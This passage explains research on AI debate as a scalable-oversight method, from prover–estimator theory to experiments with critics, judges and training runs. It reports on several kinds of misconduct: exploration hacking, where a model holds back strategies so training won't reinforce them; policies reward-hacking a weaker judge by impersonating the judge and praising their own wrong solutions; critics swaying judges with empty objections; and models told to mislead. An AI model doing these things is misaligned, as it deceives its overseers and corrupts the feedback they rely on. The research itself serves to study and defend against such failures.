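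Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, although the argument as a whole is certainly wrong. If the prover claims that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. The prover also receives an initial reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with its answer, and here the estimator gives that answer a low probability.

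An honest prover can still beat an estimator that gives its claims unfairly low probabilities by repeatedly choosing the subclaim whose probability is least accurate. Eventually the estimator either contradicts its earlier figure or reaches a question that the human judge settles against it. The rewards grow each round, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims earns at least a known minimum reward against any estimator, if its argument is stable. Second, for any dishonest prover, whether or not its argument is stable, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low while using only a limited multiple of the prover's computation.

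An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with ten indispensable steps has ρ = 10, because if each step has a 10% chance of error and the errors never coincide, the proof is certain to be wrong. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, including correct ones, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, and suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

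The guarantees concern average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about particular questions. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no way to train one, because constructing it requires the true answers at every step. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

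### The 2026 attempt to implement it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with this protocol on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to verdicts from stronger commercial models, which stood in for the human judge. They updated the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO.

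Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without a clear trend. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were nearly all close to 50%.

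Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. But the prover barely changed and seldom earned a positive reward, which is weak evidence of exploitation. They also blame a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but their set-up leaves simpler explanations open. Training ran for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover once every five, so the prover received at most about 20 updates. The models were small, the debates shallow and the verdicts noisy. The estimator learned from labelled examples rather than from the opposing reward, so the training wasn't fully zero-sum. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the results don't refute the theory, and they never tested obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that small models can fail to produce coherent subclaims and useful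 probabilities, without which the protocol's incentives can't have any effect.

### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer would have to show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that the agent is mostly correct at that equilibrium, that it remains mostly correct in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

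Three claims support the one about equilibrium:

- A pair of models that plays close to the equilibrium exists within realistic limits on computation. A proof would establish this.
- Training has settled at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either player. Diminishing returns from further training would be evidence, along with outputs that look reasonable.
- The local equilibrium is close to a global one, so no very different policy would earn either player much more.

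Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for the last of these. Efficient algorithms can solve games of this kind when every strategy can be listed in a table, but a language model has too many possible outputs to list. The developer would also have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain rewarding strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A critic might, for instance, never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues admit that their choice of exploration hacking as the main danger is mostly a hunch.

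Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that neither model is passing up much reward. One test is to freeze the answerer and train the critic further. If the answerer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably wasn't missing many effective critiques. This test is weaker if the critic is avoiding such critiques, since more training can reinforce only what the critic tries. Another proposal is to sample many responses from a trusted model and use the best to estimate what the trained model should have discovered. Buhl and colleagues expect that a guarantee will also need new methods for examining a model's internal workings. They conclude that the safety case isn't strong with current techniques.

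### The objection that training may miss the equilibrium

All the theoretical results describe optimal or nearly optimal play, which training may not produce. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues for mentioning the zero-sum game without formally analysing it. Irving and colleagues did raise the problem of training, and described how it could cycle. Both agents would learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer met any, and then one would start lying again and win for a while.

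One reply is that self-play has produced very strong players of Go and chess without a theory that guaranteed success. As one player improves, the other has to improve too. Developers can also keep earlier versions of the players as opponents, which sometimes prevents cycles. The success in Go suggests that training can find strong play, but the rules of Go identify the winner without error, and when a fallible judge picks the winner, stronger play could mean better persuasion.

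Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to the critic for each update to the answerer, so the answerer always trains against something close to the best reply. Their theorem also allows for approximate equilibria, but they must be very close to exact. It guarantees an accuracy above 1 − 5ε if neither player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing its strategy, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, accuracy is above 75% if the possible gain is below about 0.0002, in a game where a player can score up to 1 in the last round alone. Training that doesn't get this close to equilibrium could still produce accurate answers, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

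They add that a developer could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, because a dishonest prover can't earn the minimum reward an honest prover would get against a good estimator. A dishonest prover can earn that much if the estimator is poor, so the developer would first have to know that the estimator was well trained.

An answerer can also improve without reaching an equilibrium, as long as correct answers score higher than wrong ones after the current critic has critiqued them. A developer who relies on this weaker condition can't appeal to the debate theorems and has to measure whether the answers are improving.

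## Does one critique help a judge as much as a longer debate?

In theory, a longer debate can settle questions that a single critique can't. But each extra turn takes more computation, so developers need to know how much it helps with current models. Researchers can test this without training any models, by having existing ones write answers and arguments and measuring how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, an early test, found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy but had mixed results compared with a judge working alone, and that the number of turns made little difference.

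### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues paired strong models with weaker judges from the same developer. The strong model wrote an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The two copies then exchanged speeches, and the judge, which could see the task and the answer, decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the answerer defended its answer and there was no critic. Each format also had a short version without speeches. The short consultancy showed the judge only the answer, and the short debate added the critic's opening assessment.

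The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check whether a program was correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer has to be right.

Plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts nearly everything when most answers are right, so Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. The F1 score for right answers is

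F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *c* the number of right answers it rejects. The F1 score for wrong answers uses the same formula, except that *a* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78. Gains in macro-F1 can therefore look much larger than gains in accuracy.

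| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Gain from adding the critic's opening to the answer alone | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
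| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

The gains are in macro-F1 points, and the last column covers only correct verdicts. Debate helped on the first three pairings, where accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points. The small differences on the other two could be due to chance, though the experiment could also have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

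Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pairing, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. It fell by 10.0 percentage points with Gemini and 9.2 with Opus. The share that were right but rejected changed by less than 3 points in each case. On the two Qwen pairings, doubling the computation for consultancy by adding a second consultant with its own answer did not produce a similar gain, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra text.

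For Opus, the comparison changes if the baseline is a judge that sees only the answer, as in plain RLAIF. Opus 4.5 was harsh when it judged alone, wrongly rejecting 21.0% of all answers and wrongly accepting 16.0%. The critic's opening cut wrongful rejections to 0.8%, but wrongful acceptances rose to 19.2%. A critic that is free to agree can endorse a wrong answer. This was the most common critic error in all five pairings, occurring on between 7% and 20% of all answers.

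### How much the judge needed the help

The gain on the larger Qwen pairing depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the answerer's defence and work through an example itself. Elasky and colleagues suspected that this encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, both sides correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected their description because it mistakenly concluded that one line would overwrite the end of a list, which the line just above prevented.

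They removed these instructions and, separately, replaced the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the debaters. The arguments stayed the same. The table gives the macro-F1 for each combination.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
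| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The debate score barely changed, while the consultancy score rose as the judge got better at assessing answers by itself. The last gain is small enough to be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for the original judge. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four formats, so it isn't better for every judge.

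In an earlier round of experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of incorrect answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues blamed the benchmark, and an automated review later found problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 57% of its tasks. The main study uses benchmarks with cleaner answer keys. A developer without a clean answer key would find it hard to tell whether poor results came from the debate or from the tests.

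### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why debate helped some judges and not others. The critic must classify answers as right or wrong more accurately than the judge does when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims against the task, instead of just summarising what the critic said.

A critic that is better at checking answers than at writing them won't necessarily help a judge. In every pairing, the strong model was better at checking, solving 60% to 74% of the tasks but classifying 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so neither could help its judge much.

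Checking made a difference, for example, on a programming problem that asks for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued from the correct minimum. The judge then worked out that a three-node tree has a total of at least 5, found that the program would accept a smaller total, and rejected the program.

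The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge responded with a table of test results, in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

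The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. Claude Opus labelled whether judges had done their own checking, and nobody had compared its labels with human ones. Elasky and colleagues describe the first condition as a hypothesis that their five pairings support.

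Another, simpler explanation for part of the result is that the judges copied the critic's verdict. On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, which is about what a judge would score by copying without checking anything. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check, but they checked just as often without a critic.

Copying the critic works only if the critic is free to agree. The prompts in this study described a collaborative review in which both sides could win, and the critics wrongly objected to right answers in only 1% to 11% of all cases. A zero-sum critic objects to everything, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to distinguish good objections from bad ones. Elasky and colleagues show that a critique can help a judge, but they don't test a critic with a zero-sum reward.

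### What the rebuttals added

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. On the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers with or without them. On the smaller Qwen pairing, the speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the error rate stayed nearly the same. The shorter format used about half as many tokens.

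One reason may be that the speeches rarely corrected mistakes. In a puzzle debate, the critic misread one number in the answerer's grid and called it an illegal colour. The answerer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim. In a programming debate, the critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the answerer pointed this out.

Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to verdicts on existing answers. Speeches that don't change the verdict could still help in training, for example by giving the model more varied arguments to learn from.

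### Best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment tested a critic closer to the zero-sum kind, instructing it to attack every answer and never concede. To imitate training with less compute, the group used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Like training, this favours answers that the judge scores highly, and a larger N strengthens the effect. If the judge's score rises with N while the share of right answers falls, the selection is exploiting the judge's errors.

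With a critic, the program first scores each answer after critique, either by averaging the judge's scores over ordinary critiques or by giving more weight to the critiques that lower the answer's score most. It then uses these scores to select among the answers. Here is an invented example with three answers and three critiques of each.

| Answer | Score without critique | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
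|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B, wrong but polished | 0.85 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C, wrong | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Choosing one of the three answers at random gives the right one, A, a third of the time. If the program instead draws five times, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-scoring draw, the result depends on the scores. Without critiques, B outscores A, so the program keeps A only if it draws A at least once and never draws B. The probability of that is (2/3)⁵ − (1/3)⁵, or about 13%, which is worse than choosing at random. With critiques, A has the highest score, so the program keeps A if it draws it at least once, which happens about 87% of the time.

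The average and the lowest score lead to the same choice here, so a better critic wouldn't change the result. It would matter if good critiques were rare. For example, if the first two critiques of B had left its score at 0.85 and 0.80, its average would be 0.57 and B would beat A. The program would then have to favour the strongest critique to select the right answer.

In the real experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no". This method produces a finely graded score from a single word, but the judge can't reason before answering.

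The main results cover 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet could answer sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by 20 points. Adding a critic countered overfitting to the judge on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering the judge's scores and raising accuracy. Adding a reply from the answerer improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the reply reduced accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the proofs.

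The critique and reply might have helped only because they added more text. To test this, Arcadia Alignment had the answerer think without a debate, using as much text as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles. Extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs, so a developer would gain more there by using the computation for the answerer.

### Does the critic need to be optimised?

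Favouring the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy overall. It improved accuracy on five of ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques contained numerical counterexamples that the weaker ones lacked. It reduced accuracy on one problem where even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample.

Arcadia Alignment concludes that optimising the critic could still prove useful, unnecessary or harmful. As the selection becomes stricter, the result depends on fewer of the 50 critiques and becomes noisier, so the experiment could miss a small benefit. The group also suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or that a stronger critic may help only once the answerer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

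A follow-up comment on the study separated two ways to use extra critiques and replies. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques and replies had a large effect. Selecting the most damaging ones added little, except on programming problems when a reply was included. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to sample several critiques of each answer than to search for the most damaging one.

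Best-of-N selection also leaves out an important part of training. A trained model can learn a trick that fools the judge on every question, but best-of-N selection starts afresh on each one. The critics couldn't reason privately, so they sometimes raised a fault, realised it was mistaken and moved on to another. This made the judge suspicious even when the last fault was real. Training might remove this handicap. The main conclusions held for other debaters and judges, for 30 randomly chosen questions, and for a judge that could reason before answering the programming problems. But Arcadia Alignment didn't test different debater prompts, and the samples are small.

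### When one critique is enough

The two studies reached different conclusions about replies, probably in part because their critics had different instructions. A critic that must attack every answer will raise false objections to right ones, which gives the answerer more to correct than when the critic can agree. The studies also measured different things. A reply that raises a right answer's score from 0.6 to 0.7 may not change a yes-or-no verdict, but it can move that answer above a wrong one when a program or training algorithm compares the two.

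Kenton and colleagues found that in trained debates, a reply helped more when the judge was weaker. But the Lean results show that a reply can also help a wrong answer get accepted. More turns can also confuse a judge on tasks with less clear-cut answers. In *MADRAG* (2026), which uses untrained debaters to help a model grade essays, a second round of argument made the grades much less reliable.

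Both main studies used tasks that suit a single critique, since one failing input proves a program wrong and one wrong cell proves a puzzle answer wrong. Neither tested errors that take several turns to expose, such as a wrong count of primes, so their results don't show that longer debates are unnecessary for those errors.

A single critique is a sensible default for tasks where one checkable fact can refute an answer, if the critic is free to agree and is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing this beforehand on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong. A zero-sum critic always objects, so comparing its verdicts with the judge's would be pointless. The developer would need to measure whether right answers still score higher than wrong ones after the critique, and add a reply to the critique if doing so widens that gap.

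## What happened when models were trained against a rewarded critic?

Tests on existing models give only indirect evidence of what an answerer will learn from thousands of encounters with the same judge. Direct evidence requires training runs, and few exist. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained models to debate questions about short stories, with each debater assigned one of two answers to defend. It measured whether the judge chose better, so it couldn't show whether a model learns to give better answers of its own.

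Later studies let the answerer choose its answer, rewarded a critic when that answer failed, and compared the answers with the truth. Kenton and colleagues used a judge model that the critic could persuade, as did Wells and colleagues (2026) in concurrent work. *RLAC* (November 2025) uses a validator to settle each dispute.

| Study | Task | Models trained | What settles the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
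| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy in both roles | A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Wells and colleagues | Harder problems from the MATH dataset | Qwen3-30B in both roles | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| *RLAC* | Short biographies and computer programs | Separate answerer and critic, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters | A fact check or a test run |

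### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues set out to simulate a developer using an older model to supervise a stronger new one. They took problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and held back half for validation. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in an RLVR run, which used them to compute the reward and gave an approximate ceiling on accuracy.

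| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate, one critique | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

The share of the gap that the critic closed is its gain over plain RLAIF divided by RLVR's gain over plain RLAIF:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's abstract. It amounts to about two percentage points, and plain RLAIF had already achieved more than half of RLVR's improvement.

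Without a critic, accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak and then stayed roughly level. The difference after the peak matters because developers who need a judge don't have an answer key. They couldn't tell when to stop the run without a critic, since the judge's rising scores would make training look as if it was still going well.

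### Measuring the judge

To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 75 of them right.

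| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

The reward rose because the judge accepted nearly everything. The answers did not improve, and the MCC more than halved. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC. The MCC fell steadily in runs without a critic and held up much longer in runs with one.

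The MCC always has the same sign as D, the quantity from the analysis by Rad and colleagues that subtracts the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones. This is because the MCC's numerator equals D times the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones. A positive MCC doesn't guarantee that training will improve the answers, because some kinds of wrong answer can outscore right ones even if the average wrong answer doesn't. The MCC also pools verdicts from different problems, whereas training compares answers to the same problem. A judge that accepts most answers to easy problems and few answers to hard ones will have a positive MCC even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within a problem.

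### How the policy fooled the judge

In the runs without a critic, the policy learned to add comments in the voice of the judge, or of the opponent its prompt had told it to expect. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the solution.

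In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the letter on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy answered 2⁷ = 128, reasoning that any selection of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704. After its solution, the policy also wrote remarks for the opponent and the judge, in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The real judge went through the policy's argument and accepted it.

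When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, validation accuracy suffered in both the RLVR and plain RLAIF runs, but the RLVR run lost more of its validation reward. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps only with questions that need it. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the policy a trick that it then uses everywhere.

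In solutions from late in the debate runs, the answerer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not appear. The critic could also give the judge something specific to check. In one exchange about two thirds of the way through training, the answerer gave the minimum of an expression as roughly 15.86, but the true minimum is roughly 15.97. The critic pointed out that the answer would require an equation to have three positive roots when it had only one real root, and the judge ruled against the answer.

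Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why accuracy peaked higher with a critic. They hypothesize that the judge stayed informative for longer, so the policy spent more of its training learning mathematics. They also don't know why accuracy levelled off below the RLVR result. In their comparison of saved versions of the two players, the critic stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training and the answerer at about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. They saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which the players forget and relearn how to expose lies.

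### How firm is the result?

The 45% figure is sensitive to small errors because it is the ratio of two small differences. If the true peak for plain RLAIF were one point higher, the critic would have closed 30% of the gap. If the RLVR peak were one point lower, the figure would be 57%. The RLVR peak comes from a single run.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is truly higher than that of plain RLAIF. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. The four debate runs also differed in set-up, three in the word limit for the critique and one in the prompt, though all four behaved similarly.

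A larger doubt is that the debate runs may have been more stable partly because their answerer learned more slowly. Its learning rate was lower and only about half of each batch trained it, so it would also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A plain RLAIF run with the same low learning rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic, but the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds. Slow learning alone doesn't easily explain why the answerer trained with a critic exceeded the best accuracy of the plain runs, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise peak accuracy too.

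The task also made the critic's job harder than it might be elsewhere, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge needs to check only one disputed point. But mathematics gives the judge a firm basis for rejecting a bad argument. Kenton and colleagues warn that a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one when correctness is a matter of opinion.

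### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a judge that could hardly solve the problems, because they had switched off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The plain RLAIF policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the answerer reply to the critic slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest with plain RLAIF and highest with the reply. Training with the weakened judge and the reply produced answers nearly as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs, the reply did not help the ordinary judge, perhaps because one critique already kept its verdicts stable.

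The weakened judge with a reply had a lower MCC than the ordinary judge with one critique, but the two declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This makes sense because a noisy judge that keeps favouring right answers will still improve the policy slowly, while a better judge that the policy learns to fool will eventually reward wrong answers. The reply may not fully explain the delay in hacking, though, because adding a turn also reduces the share of training that goes to the first answer, and slower learning would delay hacking too.

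In another test, the prompt told the answerer to give a convincing but wrong final answer. At first it did, though sometimes clumsily, as in one solution that included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started very low, but during training the answerer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, and accuracy recovered to a peak similar to that of the ordinary runs. With the weakened judge, accuracy recovered even when the prompt also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict, although the judge's verdicts got worse.

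This result supports only limited conclusions. The recovery isn't specific to debate, because the policy also recovered without a critic, although the run with a critic reached higher accuracy and kept the judge more reliable. The instruction also conflicted directly with the reward. Wrong answers earned less on average, so reinforcement learning made them less common. A model that had learned to mislead the judge only on questions where the judge wouldn't catch it would lose no reward by doing so. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave misbehaviour learned through training to future work.

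Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the judge more reliable without a critic. In one version, the answerer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in plain RLAIF and then fell faster. They suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics. They report that every policy they trained on a judge's rewards without an opponent learned to hack the judge.

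### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

Wells and colleagues used a format they called Propose-Critique-Decide to train Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a public collection of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the two-turn version, the answerer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn version added a reply from the answerer and a closing statement from the critic. For comparison, they trained one policy with RLVR and another by consultancy, which has no critic. They ran each set-up with a single random seed.

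Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, RLVR ended up best, consultancy worst, and both debate formats in between. When Qwen3-30B acted as its own judge, the four curves were too close to tell apart. That judge could already classify almost every answer correctly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to sway it with harsh but empty objections. The answerer still continued to improve.

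A harsh judge can still favour right answers. Suppose 70% of the answers are right and the judge's acceptance rates change as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 50% | 71% | 30 points |
| Late | 20% | 5% | 42.5% | 15 points |

By the late stage, the judge is wrong more often than right, but a right answer is still four times as likely as a wrong one to be approved. Wells and colleagues subtracted each group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so in the example, training would still push towards correct answers, but half as strongly as before.

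The rising accuracy suggests that something like this happened, but even the consultancy run improved, and part of the gain may have another explanation. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could solve most MATH problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which left more room for improvement. The model may then have improved partly by learning to fit familiar solutions within that limit. A judge can reward that without being good at mathematics, because a solution that breaks off halfway is easy to reject.

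The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts and didn't run a version with a frozen critic. They present the result as an early sign that debate training can work and don't claim that it beats the alternatives.

Critics that sway the judge can do more harm than this. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed unless they limited the length of the critiques. Their critic had come to win on almost every problem, which left the scores bunched near zero. Training was short in the Propose-Critique-Decide runs, so the critic there may not have reached that point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) cites both projects and still describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

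### A validator in place of the judge

A critic can't win by sounding convincing if a validator checks its claims. For its first task, *RLAC* trained models to write biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. The answerer wrote ten versions of each biography, and the critic made four attempts to find a false claim in each version. The validator first checked that the claim appeared in the sentence the critic cited, so the critic couldn't gain by inventing a quotation. It then compared the claim with Wikipedia.

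FactScore, the main measure, is the share of a biography's individual facts that Wikipedia supports. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS, an earlier method, checks every fact in every training sample. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores a text without checking its facts.

| Training method | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | FactScore | Checks during training |
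|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic mainly reduced the number of checks. RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer than FactTune-FS because the validator looked only at facts the critic had picked out. The two methods were close in accuracy. RLAC's biographies contained an average of 0.8 fewer false facts, but also 0.8 fewer true ones, so part of its higher FactScore comes from stating fewer facts. A repeat with three random seeds on the smaller Qwen3-4B gives firmer evidence that RLAC has an advantage. RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the numbers of true facts were nearly the same. On articles about medical conditions, where the untrained model already scored 0.909, RLAC reached 0.955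 and FactTune-FS 0.945.

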